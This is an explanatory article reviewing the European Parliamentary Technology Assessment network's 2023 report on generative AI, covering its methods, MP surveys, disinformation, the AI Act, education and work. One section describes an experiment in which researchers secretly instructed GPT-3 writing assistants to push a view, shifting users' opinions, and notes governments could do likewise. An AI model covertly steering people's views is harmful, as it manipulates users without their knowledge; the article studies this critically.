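# The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network's 2023 report on generative AI

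## What is the report, and how was it made?

EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* (2023) is an 87-page collection of papers on how tools such as ChatGPT might affect democracy, health care, education and work. EPTA is the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which links bodies that advise parliaments on science and technology. Fifteen offices wrote one contribution each, mostly about their own country or parliament, and seven editors drew the material together in an executive summary. They all wrote within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence.

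Generative AI means AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The text tools run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to the Catalan contribution, the network works out which words are most likely to follow a sequence, a selection procedure picks one, and the system adds that word to the sequence and repeats the process. Because people wrote the training text, the output reads as though a person had written it. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The first reservation EPTA's editors list is that the models produce text that is "plausible but not necessarily truthful".

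### Technology assessment and its network

Technology assessment (TA) studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform political decisions and public debate. EPTA's *What is Technology Assessment?* gives examples that include nanotechnology in health care and privacy in e-government. EPTA credits the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment with pioneering the work in the 1970s. Congress ended that office's funding in 1995, according to the International Association for Impact Assessment, but by then several European parliaments had their own TA offices.

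Parliaments fund technology assessment (TA) because their members vote on energy systems, medical technology and data protection, and few of them have studied any of these. EPTA's *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment Network* says that members wanted balanced and independent information, and that the founders of the offices wanted to strengthen parliaments in the political arena. Independent information serves the second aim too, since a parliament that takes its facts from ministries or companies is badly placed to question either. Demand was high in 2023. The Norwegian Board of Technology had given more than 50 presentations on generative AI by the time it wrote its contribution. The German Bundestag had commissioned a study of ChatGPT from its TA office, TAB, and the leadership of both French chambers had asked their joint office, OPECST, for a new report on generative AI.

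Six technology assessment (TA) offices founded EPTA in 1990 on the initiative of Lord Kennet, who chaired the advisory board of the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). They were the offices of the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and the European Parliament. This account comes from *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, an article in the TA journal TATuP. The member offices vary considerably in form. Greece has a parliamentary committee for TA, Sweden has a secretariat inside the parliament's administration, and the Dutch Rathenau Instituut is an independent institute.

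Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, serve a parliament, and have its own budget and secretariat, among other conditions. An office that meets only some of these conditions can join as an associate, which lets it take part in all activities but not vote in the EPTA Council, the network's steering body. EPTA currently lists 12 full members and 11 associates. Eleven full members contributed to the 2023 report (Finland's Committee for the Future did not), as did three associates, from Denmark, Japan and Portugal. The fifteenth contribution came from Lithuania, which is on neither list. The US Government Accountability Office is an associate but did not contribute, so the report has no chapter from the country whose companies led the development of generative AI.

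The presidency moves to a different office each year. That office coordinates the network's activities and hosts the annual conference and the meetings of the Council and the directors. Nentwich (2016) described the usual format as a one-day symposium in the host's parliament, with a comparative report on the same topic. The topic was innovation and climate change in 2015 and the future of labour in the digital era in 2016. The network also published reports on artificial intelligence in 2018 and on AI and democracy in 2024.

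### Seven editors and fifteen contributions

CAPCIT, the Catalan parliament's advisory board for science and technology, held the EPTA presidency in 2023 and initiated the report. It had also held the presidency in 2012, as TAB's *EPTA network as guest in Barcelona* (2012) records. The editors were Ferran Domínguez and Clara Marsan from CAPCIT, Bjørn Bedsted and Nicklas Bang Bådum from the Danish Board of Technology, Reinhard Grünwald and Steffen Albrecht from TAB, and Tore Tennøe from the Norwegian Board of Technology. Albrecht had also written TAB's ChatGPT study for the Bundestag in 2023.

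EPTA's project database lists the work as running from May to November 2023. Most of the writing seems to have been done in late summer. The Swedish text is dated 31 August, the Swiss office says it was writing in August, and the Portuguese authors asked a chatbot a question as late as 9 September. EPTA's catalogue gives the date of issue as 7 October, two days before the conference in Barcelona. The editors therefore had at most four weeks with the finished Portuguese text.

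The report contains uncorrected mistakes that show it was made in haste. Several offices worked from a common set of headings, which included "What are the lessons learned from TA?". The Lithuanian contribution has "What are the lessons learned from AI?" instead, and answers that question. The Portuguese contribution abbreviates generative AI to "AGI", which normally stands for artificial general intelligence, a different and much more ambitious idea.

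The ten-page executive summary introduces the technology, describes every contribution except the French one in a section on the role of technology assessment, and reports the views of members of parliament. It then has a section each on democracy, health, education and work. The contributions follow in alphabetical order, and most offices chose one of these four themes. Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland wrote about democracy, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Portugal and the UK about work, and Catalonia and Japan about education. The European Parliament's office (STOA), France's OPECST and Germany's TAB covered the whole subject.

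No office chose health as its topic, so the summary's health section, about a page and a half long, relies on a 2022 study of AI in the clinic by the Norwegian Board of Technology, a *Nature* article on medical AI and an OECD paper for the G7. These are respectable sources, but the only material on individual countries' experience is scattered remarks, mainly from German and Swiss MPs.

The contributions are also unevenly sourced. OPECST's is two pages long and largely restates the position of its 2017 report on AI. The Swedish secretariat compiled parliamentary and government statements, mostly from 2018 to 2021, and noted that parliament had not yet done any formal technology assessment on generative AI. Portugal's runs to eight pages and has a long bibliography. The summary gives them all similar weight.

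### The questions to members of parliament

EPTA wanted to know what legislators themselves understood, so it invited the offices to put six questions to their MPs. In brief, the MP questionnaire asked:

1. What first comes to mind when you hear "generative artificial intelligence"?
2. Is there a relationship between generative AI and democracy?
3. Which policy areas will most likely have to deal with it?
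4. How could it affect jobs and work?
5. Has your parliament discussed it, or does it plan to?
6. What knowledge do you need to make decisions about it, and how can your TA institution support you?

In the printed list of questions, only democracy and work have their own question. Yet the editors refer to MPs who responded to "the question on AI and education", and the German and Swiss contributions report answers on education and health at some length. Some offices probably sent a fuller version than the printed one. STOA printed answers to five of the six questions, leaving out the fifth. To collect answers, the Danish office held interviews, while the Austrian and Swiss offices sent out a form.

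| What the contribution reports | Contributions |
|---|---|
| A number of MPs | Denmark (6), Germany (6), Austria (2 of a possible 5), Switzerland (2 of 4 asked), the Netherlands (apparently 2) |
| Views, without a number | Catalonia, European Parliament, Lithuania, Norway |
| No answers obtained | Portugal, Sweden |
| Committee reports in place of answers | United Kingdom |
| Nothing about the questionnaire | France, Greece, Japan |

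The firm numbers add up to 16 people in four parliaments. The Dutch figure of two, which would bring the total to 18, is inferred from wording that contrasts what "one" MP thinks with what "the other" thinks. The Austrian office (the Institute of Technology Assessment, ITA) explained that the questionnaire went out as the summer recess began, so only a Green and a Social Democrat answered in time.

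Two contributions at the end of the report need careful reading on this point. The Swiss one mentions 23 MPs, but they took part in a separate survey on deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). The Swiss office, TA-SWISS, had commissioned that survey, which took place in February 2023, before the EPTA project began. In the UK contribution, POST summarised two committee reports under a heading about what MPs think. One was from the House of Lords, whose members are not MPs, and dealt with the shortage of science and engineering skills.

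A sample like this can show which arguments legislators are making and how they put them. It can also show a TA office what its readers do not know, and finding that out was a large part of the point. It cannot show how common a view is, or whether Danish MPs differ from German ones. In one of the report's few exact counts, five of the six German MPs expected fundamental changes in the job market. Even if TAB had drawn those six at random from the Bundestag's more than 700 members, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole chamber that held this view would run from about 36% to almost 100%. There is no sign that any office drew at random. The Austrian and Swiss offices approached MPs who already sat on bodies concerned with science or technology, and only some of those replied. These MPs probably know more about AI than their colleagues.

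EPTA's editors wrote that "most members of parliament" associate generative AI with content that a machine produces without human supervision, and that most of them stressed that it is a tool with opportunities and risks. This has no support as a statement about European parliamentarians. The editors presumably meant most of those who answered, and the education section uses the better wording, "most MPs who responded".

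Even on that reading, the first claim is doubtful. The Danish Board of Technology found that the six MPs it interviewed did not distinguish between generative AI and AI in general, and they make up at least a third of the respondents in the firm count. CAPCIT reported that Catalan policymakers often confuse the term with machine learning, or even misinformation. The summary presents legislators' understanding as clearer than the contributions do. The Norwegian office made a similar mistake when it wrote that "most parliamentarians" had experimented with the tools but gave no number.

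### Early users, the offices among them

When the offices wrote the report, most people in the countries with usage figures had not yet tried ChatGPT. In Germany, a survey by the Center for Advanced Internet Studies at the end of January 2023 found that 11% of adults had used it and 3% used it regularly. By the end of April, 23% had used it at least once, according to a survey for TÜV-Verband, an association of technical inspection companies. The doubling is approximate because the surveys were different. But the share who had heard of ChatGPT rose from about a quarter to 83% in the same three months, and different methods are unlikely to explain much of that rise. In Austria, about 18% of respondents had used it by March, as had about 34% of those under 28.

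Outside Germany and Austria, the offices had little survey data, so the report's statements about public use there are mostly impressions. The Lithuanian office knew of no survey on generative AI, the Rathenau Instituut knew of no official survey on its use, and TA-SWISS found no comprehensive survey of citizens' attitudes. STOA noted that the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, had not yet covered the subject.

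Some of the offices were early users of generative AI, and three of them included chatbot output in the report. The executive summary's section on technology assessment opens with a question to ChatGPT, "What is technology assessment?" The editors printed the beginning and end of the reply, which describes a "systematic and interdisciplinary process" for evaluating the effects of new technologies, and remarked that it was difficult to criticise. The definition is fair but wordy. The printed parts do not mention parliaments, which EPTA exists to serve, so the editors had to add that from the network's earlier reports. Using ChatGPT here carried little risk, because the editors knew the subject and could check every word. It was still an odd choice, because the network had its own definition and the same page warns that such systems are not trustworthy.

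The Lithuanian office went further and named ChatGPT as co-author of one answer, on how generative AI could help the Lithuanian parliament. According to a note, the office used the chatbot to help with "the creative block", generate individual sentences and paragraphs, and consider various uses. The answer lists ten applications, including translation, citizen service and tracing decisions with blockchain, a type of shared digital record. The disclosure is to the office's credit, but it does not show which sentences ChatGPT wrote. The answer also appears under the heading "What do your MPs think about it?", where a reader expects the views of elected people.

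The Portuguese contribution used chatbot output as evidence. António Moniz, Marta Candeias and Nuno Boavida, of the Observatory of Technology Assessment, asked ChatGPT in May 2023 and Google's Bard in September where each could have an impact. ChatGPT listed customer service, education, healthcare, content creation, personal assistants and financial services. Bard listed four of the same fields, named medical research instead of healthcare, and added research and disaster relief. The authors concluded from this similarity that "the eventual impacts can be anticipated".

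The conclusion does not follow, because both systems learned from large bodies of public text, which probably overlapped and included a great deal of speculation about what chatbots would be good for. If both repeat that speculation, their agreement shows that it was widespread. The replies also read like advertising. ChatGPT called itself a "powerful language model" and predicted more innovative uses. The three authors did add reservations, for instance that teachers strongly opposed the tools and that first responders might resist them in disaster relief. They also had better evidence from a 2018 interview, in which a chief technology officer in the financial sector said that firms were holding back many algorithms until staff reached pre-retirement age, to keep the social peace.

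## What did it say about disinformation, democracy and regulation?

The MPs who answered EPTA's question about democracy wrote mostly about dangers, and many mentioned disinformation. EPTA's editors and the Norwegian, Danish and Swiss offices feared roughly the same sequence of events. Generative AI makes convincing text, pictures and voices cheap to produce, so people who want to deceive can make far more of them. Readers then find it harder to tell whether an article, photograph or online user is genuine. Some believe false things, political camps become more divided, and eventually people lose trust in the media and democratic institutions.

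The Norwegian Board of Technology pointed out that language models also produce false statements by accident, so this can happen without anyone lying. It also worried that conversations with ChatGPT or Snapchat's My AI are private, so outsiders cannot see a chatbot's answers to voters. Danish MPs feared trolls working for foreign regimes. They also saw a risk that politicians could misjudge public opinion by relying on social media full of synthetic content. The Swiss office, whose country holds frequent popular votes, also raised the risk of astroturfing, in which bots simulate a grassroots movement.

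The report gave fewer examples of the hoped-for benefits. EPTA's editors expected that tools that translate and simplify complicated texts would help more people follow politics and express a view. Danish MPs said generative AI lets people with dyslexia write with more confidence, and imagined new kinds of polls for consulting citizens. The Swiss office thought text generators could help groups with little money or writing skill. It cited Politbot, a chatbot that answered questions about the parties' positions before the 2023 election, but admitted that the opportunities were "less tangible for the time being".

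The hopes and fears both arise because generative AI greatly reduces the effort of writing. It can help a citizen with dyslexia send a persuasive letter to parliament, but it can also help an astroturfer send ten thousand. By making it easier for people to take part in a consultation, AI also makes it easier to swamp the process with submissions.

### What had happened, and what was forecast

Most of this was forecast, and the editors generally wrote "might" and "could". By October 2023 the offices had observed that the tools were cheap and widely available, that newsrooms and public agencies were trying them, and that a Swiss party had used AI in a campaign. They also cited research that had found social and political bias in the models. They had no measurements showing that generative AI had changed votes, increased polarisation or reduced trust. The Norwegian office did cite a 2022 OECD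 survey in which 77% of Norwegians trusted their government, against an OECD average of 47%. That survey predates ChatGPT, so it provides only a baseline.

The editors' main evidence on deepfakes came from Switzerland. They wrote that many Swiss MPs saw deepfakes as a high and concrete risk to democracy, and they called an AI-made campaign poster "a case in point". The poster appeared in July 2023, five months after the survey of 23 MPs, so it cannot have influenced their answers. The editors also left out that the respondents disagreed about whether the risk was already part of political discussion.

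The poster showed climate activists blocking an ambulance. No such incident had occurred in Switzerland, according to *Eyes and Ears on the Test Bench* by Karaboga, Frei and colleagues (2024), a condensed version of the finished Swiss study. Their survey covered politicians and federal staff. All respondents regarded deepfakes as a risk and thought protection was inadequate, and none named a benefit. However, they thought they were fairly unlikely to become victims or be deceived themselves.

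The word "deepfake" may partly explain the absence of benefits. In a preliminary survey of the public, Karaboga and colleagues used that word in one questionnaire and "synthetic media" in another. The two groups rated the risks about equally, but the "synthetic media" group saw considerably greater opportunities for the media and the economy.

The same study has better evidence on whether people can recognise fakes. In a survey of more than 1,300 members of the public, participants watched three deepfake videos and three genuine ones. They could barely tell them apart, and tips on what to look for did not help, although people with more experience of social media did better. Two free detection programs also gave false results, including labelling some genuine videos as fake. These findings support one step in the feared sequence, that people fail to recognise fakes, but they do not show that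 fakes were common. Slightly fewer than half of the respondents said they had ever seen one, and only 2 to 3% had made or shared one.

In October 2023, the month EPTA's report came out, Andreas Glarner, a National Councillor for the right-wing SVP, published a faked video of the Green National Councillor Sibel Arslan. The video, made by an agency, showed her making an appeal that contradicted her declared values. The University of Zurich research centre fög (2024) called it the best-known deepfake of the Swiss election year. Both the poster and the video came from domestic politics, whereas the Danish MPs had been thinking mainly of foreign regimes.

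The forecast did not come true on a large scale in the following year. TA-SWISS's *Deepfakes und manipulierte Realitäten* (2024) found no mass use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns and no "information apocalypse" by June 2024. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL reviewed that year's elections around the world. EPFL's *Can AI influence election outcomes?* reports that AI had only a marginal effect and did not decide results, but that manipulated content, boosted by algorithms, divided opinion further. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that a study of the European Parliament election reached a similar conclusion. The study also raised the concern that voters might come to doubt all campaign communication, including what is genuine. This loss of trust is the last step in the forecast and the hardest to test, because trust in politics falls for many other reasons.

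### An experiment on hidden persuasion

The Norwegian office cited an experiment with about 1,500 people as evidence that AI can influence opinion even without false content. It said that "interactions with pre-programmed chatbots" had a hidden influence on participants' attitudes. The experiment did find such an influence, but it did not use a chatbot.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The 507 people in the control group wrote unaided. The others, split into two groups, saw suggestions for continuing their text, much like predictive text in an e-mail program, and could accept them word by word. Participants did not know that the researchers had added an instruction to each request, telling the language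 model, GPT-3, to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

Independent judges then labelled the sentences. People with either assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its view of social media, whether favourable or critical. Their own opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The average shift was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by the usual convention.

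The control group had no assistant, but the two groups that had one moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the slant of the suggestions caused the shift, rather than the mere presence of an assistant. Laziness does not explain the result either, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced.

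The Norwegian office mentioned the experiment just after a study that found a liberal leaning in ChatGPT's answers. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong bias, and 86% of the full sentences their model suggested supported the intended side, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's ordinary leaning shifts opinion to the same degree. They also surveyed people in the same session, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

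Newer experiments support the central finding. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* dates the study's publication to March 2026 and lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among its topics. These are closer to what parliaments vote on than the 2023 study's topic, the merits of social media. Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on both studies, so the newer one is not an independent replication.

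One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing with an opinionated assistant stop retrieving ideas from memory and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. This fits the 2023 results, where posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If arguments had gradually persuaded the writers, the slant should have grown as they wrote.

### Denmark's dilemma

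The Danish MPs wanted to protect people from being misled, but also to protect the right to express mistaken beliefs. The Danish Board of Technology called free speech a cornerstone of the country's democracy and did not resolve the dilemma. The Danish National Center for Ethics was preparing recommendations on generative AI for summer 2024.

Under Swiss law, Karaboga and colleagues explain, people have a right to their own image, voice and name, so a deepfake that uses these without consent infringes their rights. This covers the Arslan video but probably not the ambulance poster, which misled people about a kind of event and gave no particular person grounds to complain. Swiss broadcasters must present facts objectively, but online platforms do not have to declare that a video is a deepfake. The researchers recommend that authorities force large platforms to delete deepfakes that harm individuals.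 They also want advice services for victims and for people whose posts a platform has deleted without justification. These measures address both sides of the Danish dilemma when a fake has an identifiable victim, but they do not cover general political falsehoods.

### The AI Act and models with no single use

For most of the offices, regulation meant the AI Act. The European Commission's draft sorted AI systems by risk:

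- **Unacceptable risk:** the law would ban the system.
- **High risk:** companies could sell the system if they met requirements on risk assessment, data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others.
- **Limited risk:** light transparency duties would apply.

A system's tier depended largely on its intended use. STOA, the European Parliament's office, said this left a gap because the same language model can write recipes, summarise court files or rank job applicants, and its developer may not have intended any of these uses in particular. A law based on intended purpose would therefore regulate the recruitment tool but not the model inside it, and the firm selling the tool would have to answer for training data it had never seen.

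The Commission's original proposal had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many uses. The Council, which represents the member states, proposed adding them. STOA dated the Council's position to December 2021, but the press release it linked to is from 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The two institutions still differed that November, according to García Higuera (2023) in *Generative AI*. The Council wanted providers to pass on enough information for users to identify the level of risk, while the Parliament focused on how companies design and implement the underlying models.

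STOA reported four published remedies, by Helberger and Diakopoulos; Hacker, Engel and Mauer; Küspert, Moës and Dunlop; and Engler and Renda. Two of the remedies drew on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The final AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes elements from each of the four.

| Proposal | What its authors wanted | What the final Act did |
|---|---|---|
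| Helberger and Diakopoulos | A separate risk category for general-purpose AI, and monitoring of systemic risks as in the Digital Services Act | Created a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" |
| Hacker, Engel and Mauer | A focus on specific high-risk applications, plus the Digital Services Act's system for reporting illegal content | Kept duties for high-risk applications but added duties for models whatever their use; did not add the reporting system |
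| Küspert, Moës and Dunlop | Future-proof rules that allow for complex supply chains, open-source models and different business models | Made developers inform the firms that build on their models, exempted open-source models from some duties, and let the Commission update the systemic-risk threshold |
| Engler and Renda | Less use of general-purpose AI through programming interfaces in high-risk systems, voluntary commitments, and clear responsibilities | Did not discourage such use; made the duties binding, with a voluntary code as one way to comply; made a firm that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use responsible for it |

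Helberger and Diakopoulos came closest to what the AI Act now requires. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, although some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. This closes much of the gap that STOA described, because the duties no longer depend on what the model is for.

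Intended purpose still matters in the Act's high-risk list, which includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. That entry would not cover the accidentally slanted writing assistants that Jakesch and colleagues warned about, because nobody intended the influence. The Act does require people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, with lighter rules for satire and art.

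The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". The high-risk rules have moved more slowly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for listed uses, including the one on elections, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

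### National responses

The United Kingdom, outside the EU, chose flexible guidance. In March 2023 its government published principles such as proportionality and adaptability, and said it did not initially intend to legislate because early laws could burden businesses. EPTA's editors described one British position as regulation by a code of conduct "rather than relying on legal norms". That is misleading as an account of government policy, because the UK office, POST, wrote that existing law already applied to AI and that the government would adapt it if a gap appeared. Switzerland was also cautious, keeping its rules for individual sectors and waiting for the final AI Act before deciding whether to change them.

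In Norway, two parties put rival motions to parliament. The Socialist Left Party wanted a moratorium on AI in the public sector until regulations and guidelines were in place. The Liberal Party opposed the moratorium and asked for a plan to strengthen AI research, with more students in law, ethics and the sciences. In September 2023, before parliament had debated the Liberal proposal, the government moved towards it when the prime minister announced one billion kroner for research and innovation.

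A moratorium would have interrupted work already under way. The tax administration was experimenting with automatic transcription of callers' questions, and the health directorate was exploring how to improve information for children with complex needs. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency had also issued guidelines on generative AI, which arguably met part of the Socialist Left's condition, although they were not regulations. The Norwegian office warned, however, that rushing to use the tools could lead to discrimination and arbitrary decisions.

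In April 2023, the Dutch House of Representatives called on the government to set out a vision for generative AI, including possible government action. The government published one in January 2024.

German AI companies and their 400-member association warned that the AI Act could overregulate generative AI and hold back a European industry. They also promoted the confidentiality of systems built under European data-protection law, and the developer Aleph Alpha marketed its technology as "sovereign" and "European". The companies had money at stake, and TAB, which reported their warning, gave no estimate of what the Act would cost them.

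### Publicly backed language models

Several governments also considered paying for their own language model. The Norwegian office made the fullest case, arguing that American companies train the leading models mainly on English sources and disclose little about the training. A Norwegian model could work better in Norwegian, its dialects and the country's minority languages, and it could reflect Norwegian values. Public bodies could inspect its data, and Norwegian firms would depend less on foreign suppliers.

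The same office said that training a model from scratch is expensive and needs more Norwegian text, specialist staff and access to supercomputers. Several universities had started their own projects, but nobody could guarantee the quality of the result. It was also unclear whether Norway should have one model or several, who should run them, and whether it should work with its Nordic neighbours instead.

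Catalonia had gone further. Its Aina project, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates, was already building Catalan models and planned to open them to everyone, including companies. The Catalan parliament had asked that citizens be able to use chatbots in their mother tongue. EPTA's editors listed Norway, Sweden and the UK as countries exploring national models but left out Aina, although two of the editors came from the Catalan office. They included Sweden, but the Swedish contribution does not mention a national model.

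The language argument is the strongest, because a company has little commercial reason to serve a few million speakers well. The argument about democratic control is weaker. A public model lets the state oversee the services that use it, but most private conversations may still take place on ChatGPT. Public ownership also doesn't remove the risk of hidden persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues biased their model mainly with short hidden instructions, and a government could do the same. Citizens would need to be able to inspect a public model's instructions as well as its training data.

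Some of these plans led to working institutions and models. The Barcelona centre released Salamandra in 2024, a family of open models trained on 35 European languages, including Catalan. Norway assigned its National Library to train and provide Norwegian models. The British government had announced £100 million for a taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities" in such models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which is best known for testing other developers' models.

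## What did it say about education and work?

The report groups its material on education under three headings: learning about AI, learning with AI, and AI transforming education. MPs agreed most readily on the first. An Austrian MP wanted children to understand the risks from a young age, a Danish MP wanted schools to spread the skills widely, and a German MP said teachers' "usage skills need to be significantly increased". Danish MPs also complained that primary schools were slow to teach pupils about technology. The Danish Board of Technology added that hardly anyone was discussing training for adults.

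The demand was easy to agree on because it leaves the hard choices open. The editors mention skills for building AI and for using it critically, but they don't say which should come first, at what age to teach them, or which subject should lose teaching time. Catalonia's education department was at least studying the question for its primary and secondary curricula.

### Learning with AI

Most MPs also saw opportunities in using AI to teach, and only a few considered a ban. They hoped it would adapt lessons to each pupil and help those with dyslexia or other special needs. They wanted protection for pupils' data, quality checks to help schools choose products, and no dependence on a single supplier. Norwegian MPs warned that the tools could become addictive, and German MPs warned that pupils could hand in a chatbot's work without thinking for themselves. The report cites no study that measured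 whether pupils learn more or less with a chatbot.

Japan's education ministry had the most detailed policy. Its guidelines of 4 July 2023 recommended limited trials in some primary and secondary schools, and all schools were to teach pupils to check whether information is true. The ministry called the guidelines tentative and neither banned AI nor required its use. The Japanese contribution lists examples of both kinds of use.

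| Improper use | Proper use |
|---|---|
| Letting pupils use AI freely before they have learned to handle information | Using the system's mistakes to teach pupils about its limits |
| Submitting AI output as one's own work in a report or competition | Revising sentences that the pupil has already written |
| Turning to AI from the start when writing poems or responding to music and art | Looking for missing viewpoints when a group sums up its ideas |
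| Using AI before textbooks and other checked materials | Practising English conversation |
| Grading pupils on the AI's output alone | Advanced programming |

In many of these examples, it matters when the pupil uses AI. Pupils practise writing if they write a paragraph before asking for corrections, but not if they start from a haiku the machine wrote. The ministry replaced the guidelines in December 2024 with a second version, which no longer has "tentative" in its title and gives separate advice on staff work, pupils' learning and the role of education boards.

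Teachers in Denmark wanted to know whether and how to use generative AI tools in class. The education ministry declined to issue clear guidelines but said recommendations would follow soon. Until then, Danish teachers had to decide for themselves, without the kind of guidelines available to teachers in Japan.

Japanese universities began writing their own rules in March 2023. The Japanese contribution divides them into those that urged caution and those that encouraged appropriate use. Sophia University barred students from putting AI-generated text or calculations in reports and dissertations without a teacher's permission. Nagasaki University prohibited students from presenting such content as their own, citing harm to learning and grading, leaks of personal information, and copyright concerns. The University of Tokyo, by contrast, wrote that a ban would not solve the problem and asked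 students and staff to look for good uses. Waseda University wanted students to become familiar with the tools, but it treated an AI-written paper as cheating, a rule much like Nagasaki's.

Copyright was another worry in Japan, whose law is unusually generous to AI developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which dates from a 2018 amendment, lets them copy works for training without permission, even for commercial purposes, because the copying is for data analysis rather than enjoyment of the work. The exception does not apply where copying would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner, for example by reproducing a commercial database. If the AI's output resembles an existing work and derives from it, publishing or selling that output without permission is still infringement. The Japanese authors contrasted this with EU law, which they said requires an academic research purpose. That is only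 partly right, because the EU's 2019 directive also allows commercial data mining, though unlike Japanese law it lets owners opt out.

### The Hamburg exam and what came after

Generative AI has forced schools to change most clearly in how they handle exams. In May 2023, a secondary school in Hamburg caught a pupil using ChatGPT in the Abitur, the German school-leaving exam. TAB, which had foreseen such cases in its study for the Bundestag, found the school authority's reaction "quite surprising". The authority allowed pupils to use ChatGPT if they documented it, rather than tightening the rules or the penalties. It also asked teachers to adapt their exams, and to test pupils' knowledge directly if they doubted a pupil's honesty about sources.

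EPTA's editors turned this into a statement about "school authorities in Germany", although TAB had described only Hamburg's and each of Germany's 16 states runs its own schools. The editors used the example to support the claim that most governments took a positive view of AI in teaching, but one city is weak evidence for that.

The Hamburg rule's weak point is that it depends on the pupil's honesty. That same month, the city's teachers' chamber, the Lehrer*innenkammer Hamburg, warned in its *Stellungnahme 1.0 der Lehrer*innenkammer zum Einfluss von KI-basierten Texterzeugnissen* (2023) that the standard of ChatGPT's answers was hardly distinguishable from that of pupils' or students' work. If so, a teacher cannot detect undocumented use by reading the text alone.

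Hamburg's institute for vocational education, HIBB, later issued a guideline for the city's vocational schools, *Richtlinie zum Umgang mit KI im Zusammenhang mit Leistungsbeurteilungen und Pruefungen* (2024). It permits AI as an aid in assessments and exams, lets each school's teachers' conference decide the principles, and builds on existing law about cheating.

A later dispute shows how a teacher can notice undocumented use by comparing a pupil's work with writing done under supervision. According to an order of Hamburg's administrative court, published by Justiz Hamburg (2025), a pupil handed in a "reading log" on an English book in May 2025. Pupils could work on it in class or at home. Eleven days later he took a class test on the same book and got a 4, the lowest pass. The teacher noticed that his spelling, syntax and grammar in the test differed markedly from those in the log. She concluded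 that he had used ChatGPT for the log and gave it a failing grade. In December 2025 the court rejected his urgent application against that grade.

Tohoku University in Japan had given its staff similar advice in March 2023. The university assumed that students would use AI whatever the rules were, and suggested having them write reports in class or explain them aloud before grading. A German MP gave the reason: "we want to know the skills of the learners, not the AI". Oral exams and supervised writing take up staff time, but the report does not estimate how much. This approach also leaves open which skills are still worth teaching. Grammar had given the Hamburg pupil away, but one Danish MP doubted that pupils should spend long on editing it.

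### Quantity, quality and skills

The Rathenau Instituut's contribution to EPTA's report has the clearest framework for effects on work. The framework, taken from earlier debates about robots, covers the quantity of work, its quality, and skills. Quantity means how many tasks and jobs disappear and how many new ones arise. Quality means whether jobs become more stressful and mind-numbing, or lose their dull and dangerous parts. People must also learn new skills when their roles change, and the worry is that some will not keep up. Unlike earlier automation, generative AI can also do non-routine tasks, such as drafting a letter or a news report. The institute expected the same three kinds of effect from generative AI but wrote that their size was unknown.

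The same software can make a job more pleasant and also reduce the number of people a firm needs to do it, so it helps to consider job quality and the number of jobs separately.

The main study behind the Dutch contribution is *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covers 5,172 customer-service agents who gave technical support by chat. Their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, which agents were free to ignore. In the version published in 2025, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 14% in the 2023 working paper, which the Dutch office had read.

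The effect varied greatly between workers. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. One explanation is that the assistant had learned the habits of strong agents and passed them on to weaker ones. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often, an improvement in the quality of work.

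The study is strong evidence, but only about one company and one kind of job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, had a less favourable result. AI improved the interaction with customers but not how well their problems were resolved, and it disrupted the workflow of the top performers. Neither result shows whether a company with such an assistant will employ fewer agents. The Rathenau Instituut wrote that there was not yet any empirical evidence of job losses.

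### Forecasts of job losses, and later evidence

The UK office, POST, relied on forecasts. KPMG, a consultancy, estimated in June 2023 that AI could perform 2.5% of all tasks in the UK and that 40% of jobs could see some impact within a decade. The second figure is much larger because AI can affect a job by taking over a small part of it. KPMG also expected new tasks within the affected jobs to offset half of the displacement. POST also cited a claim by Deloitte, another consultancy, that AI could raise UK labour productivity by 25% by 2035. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI, and POST gave their figures without explaining the methods.

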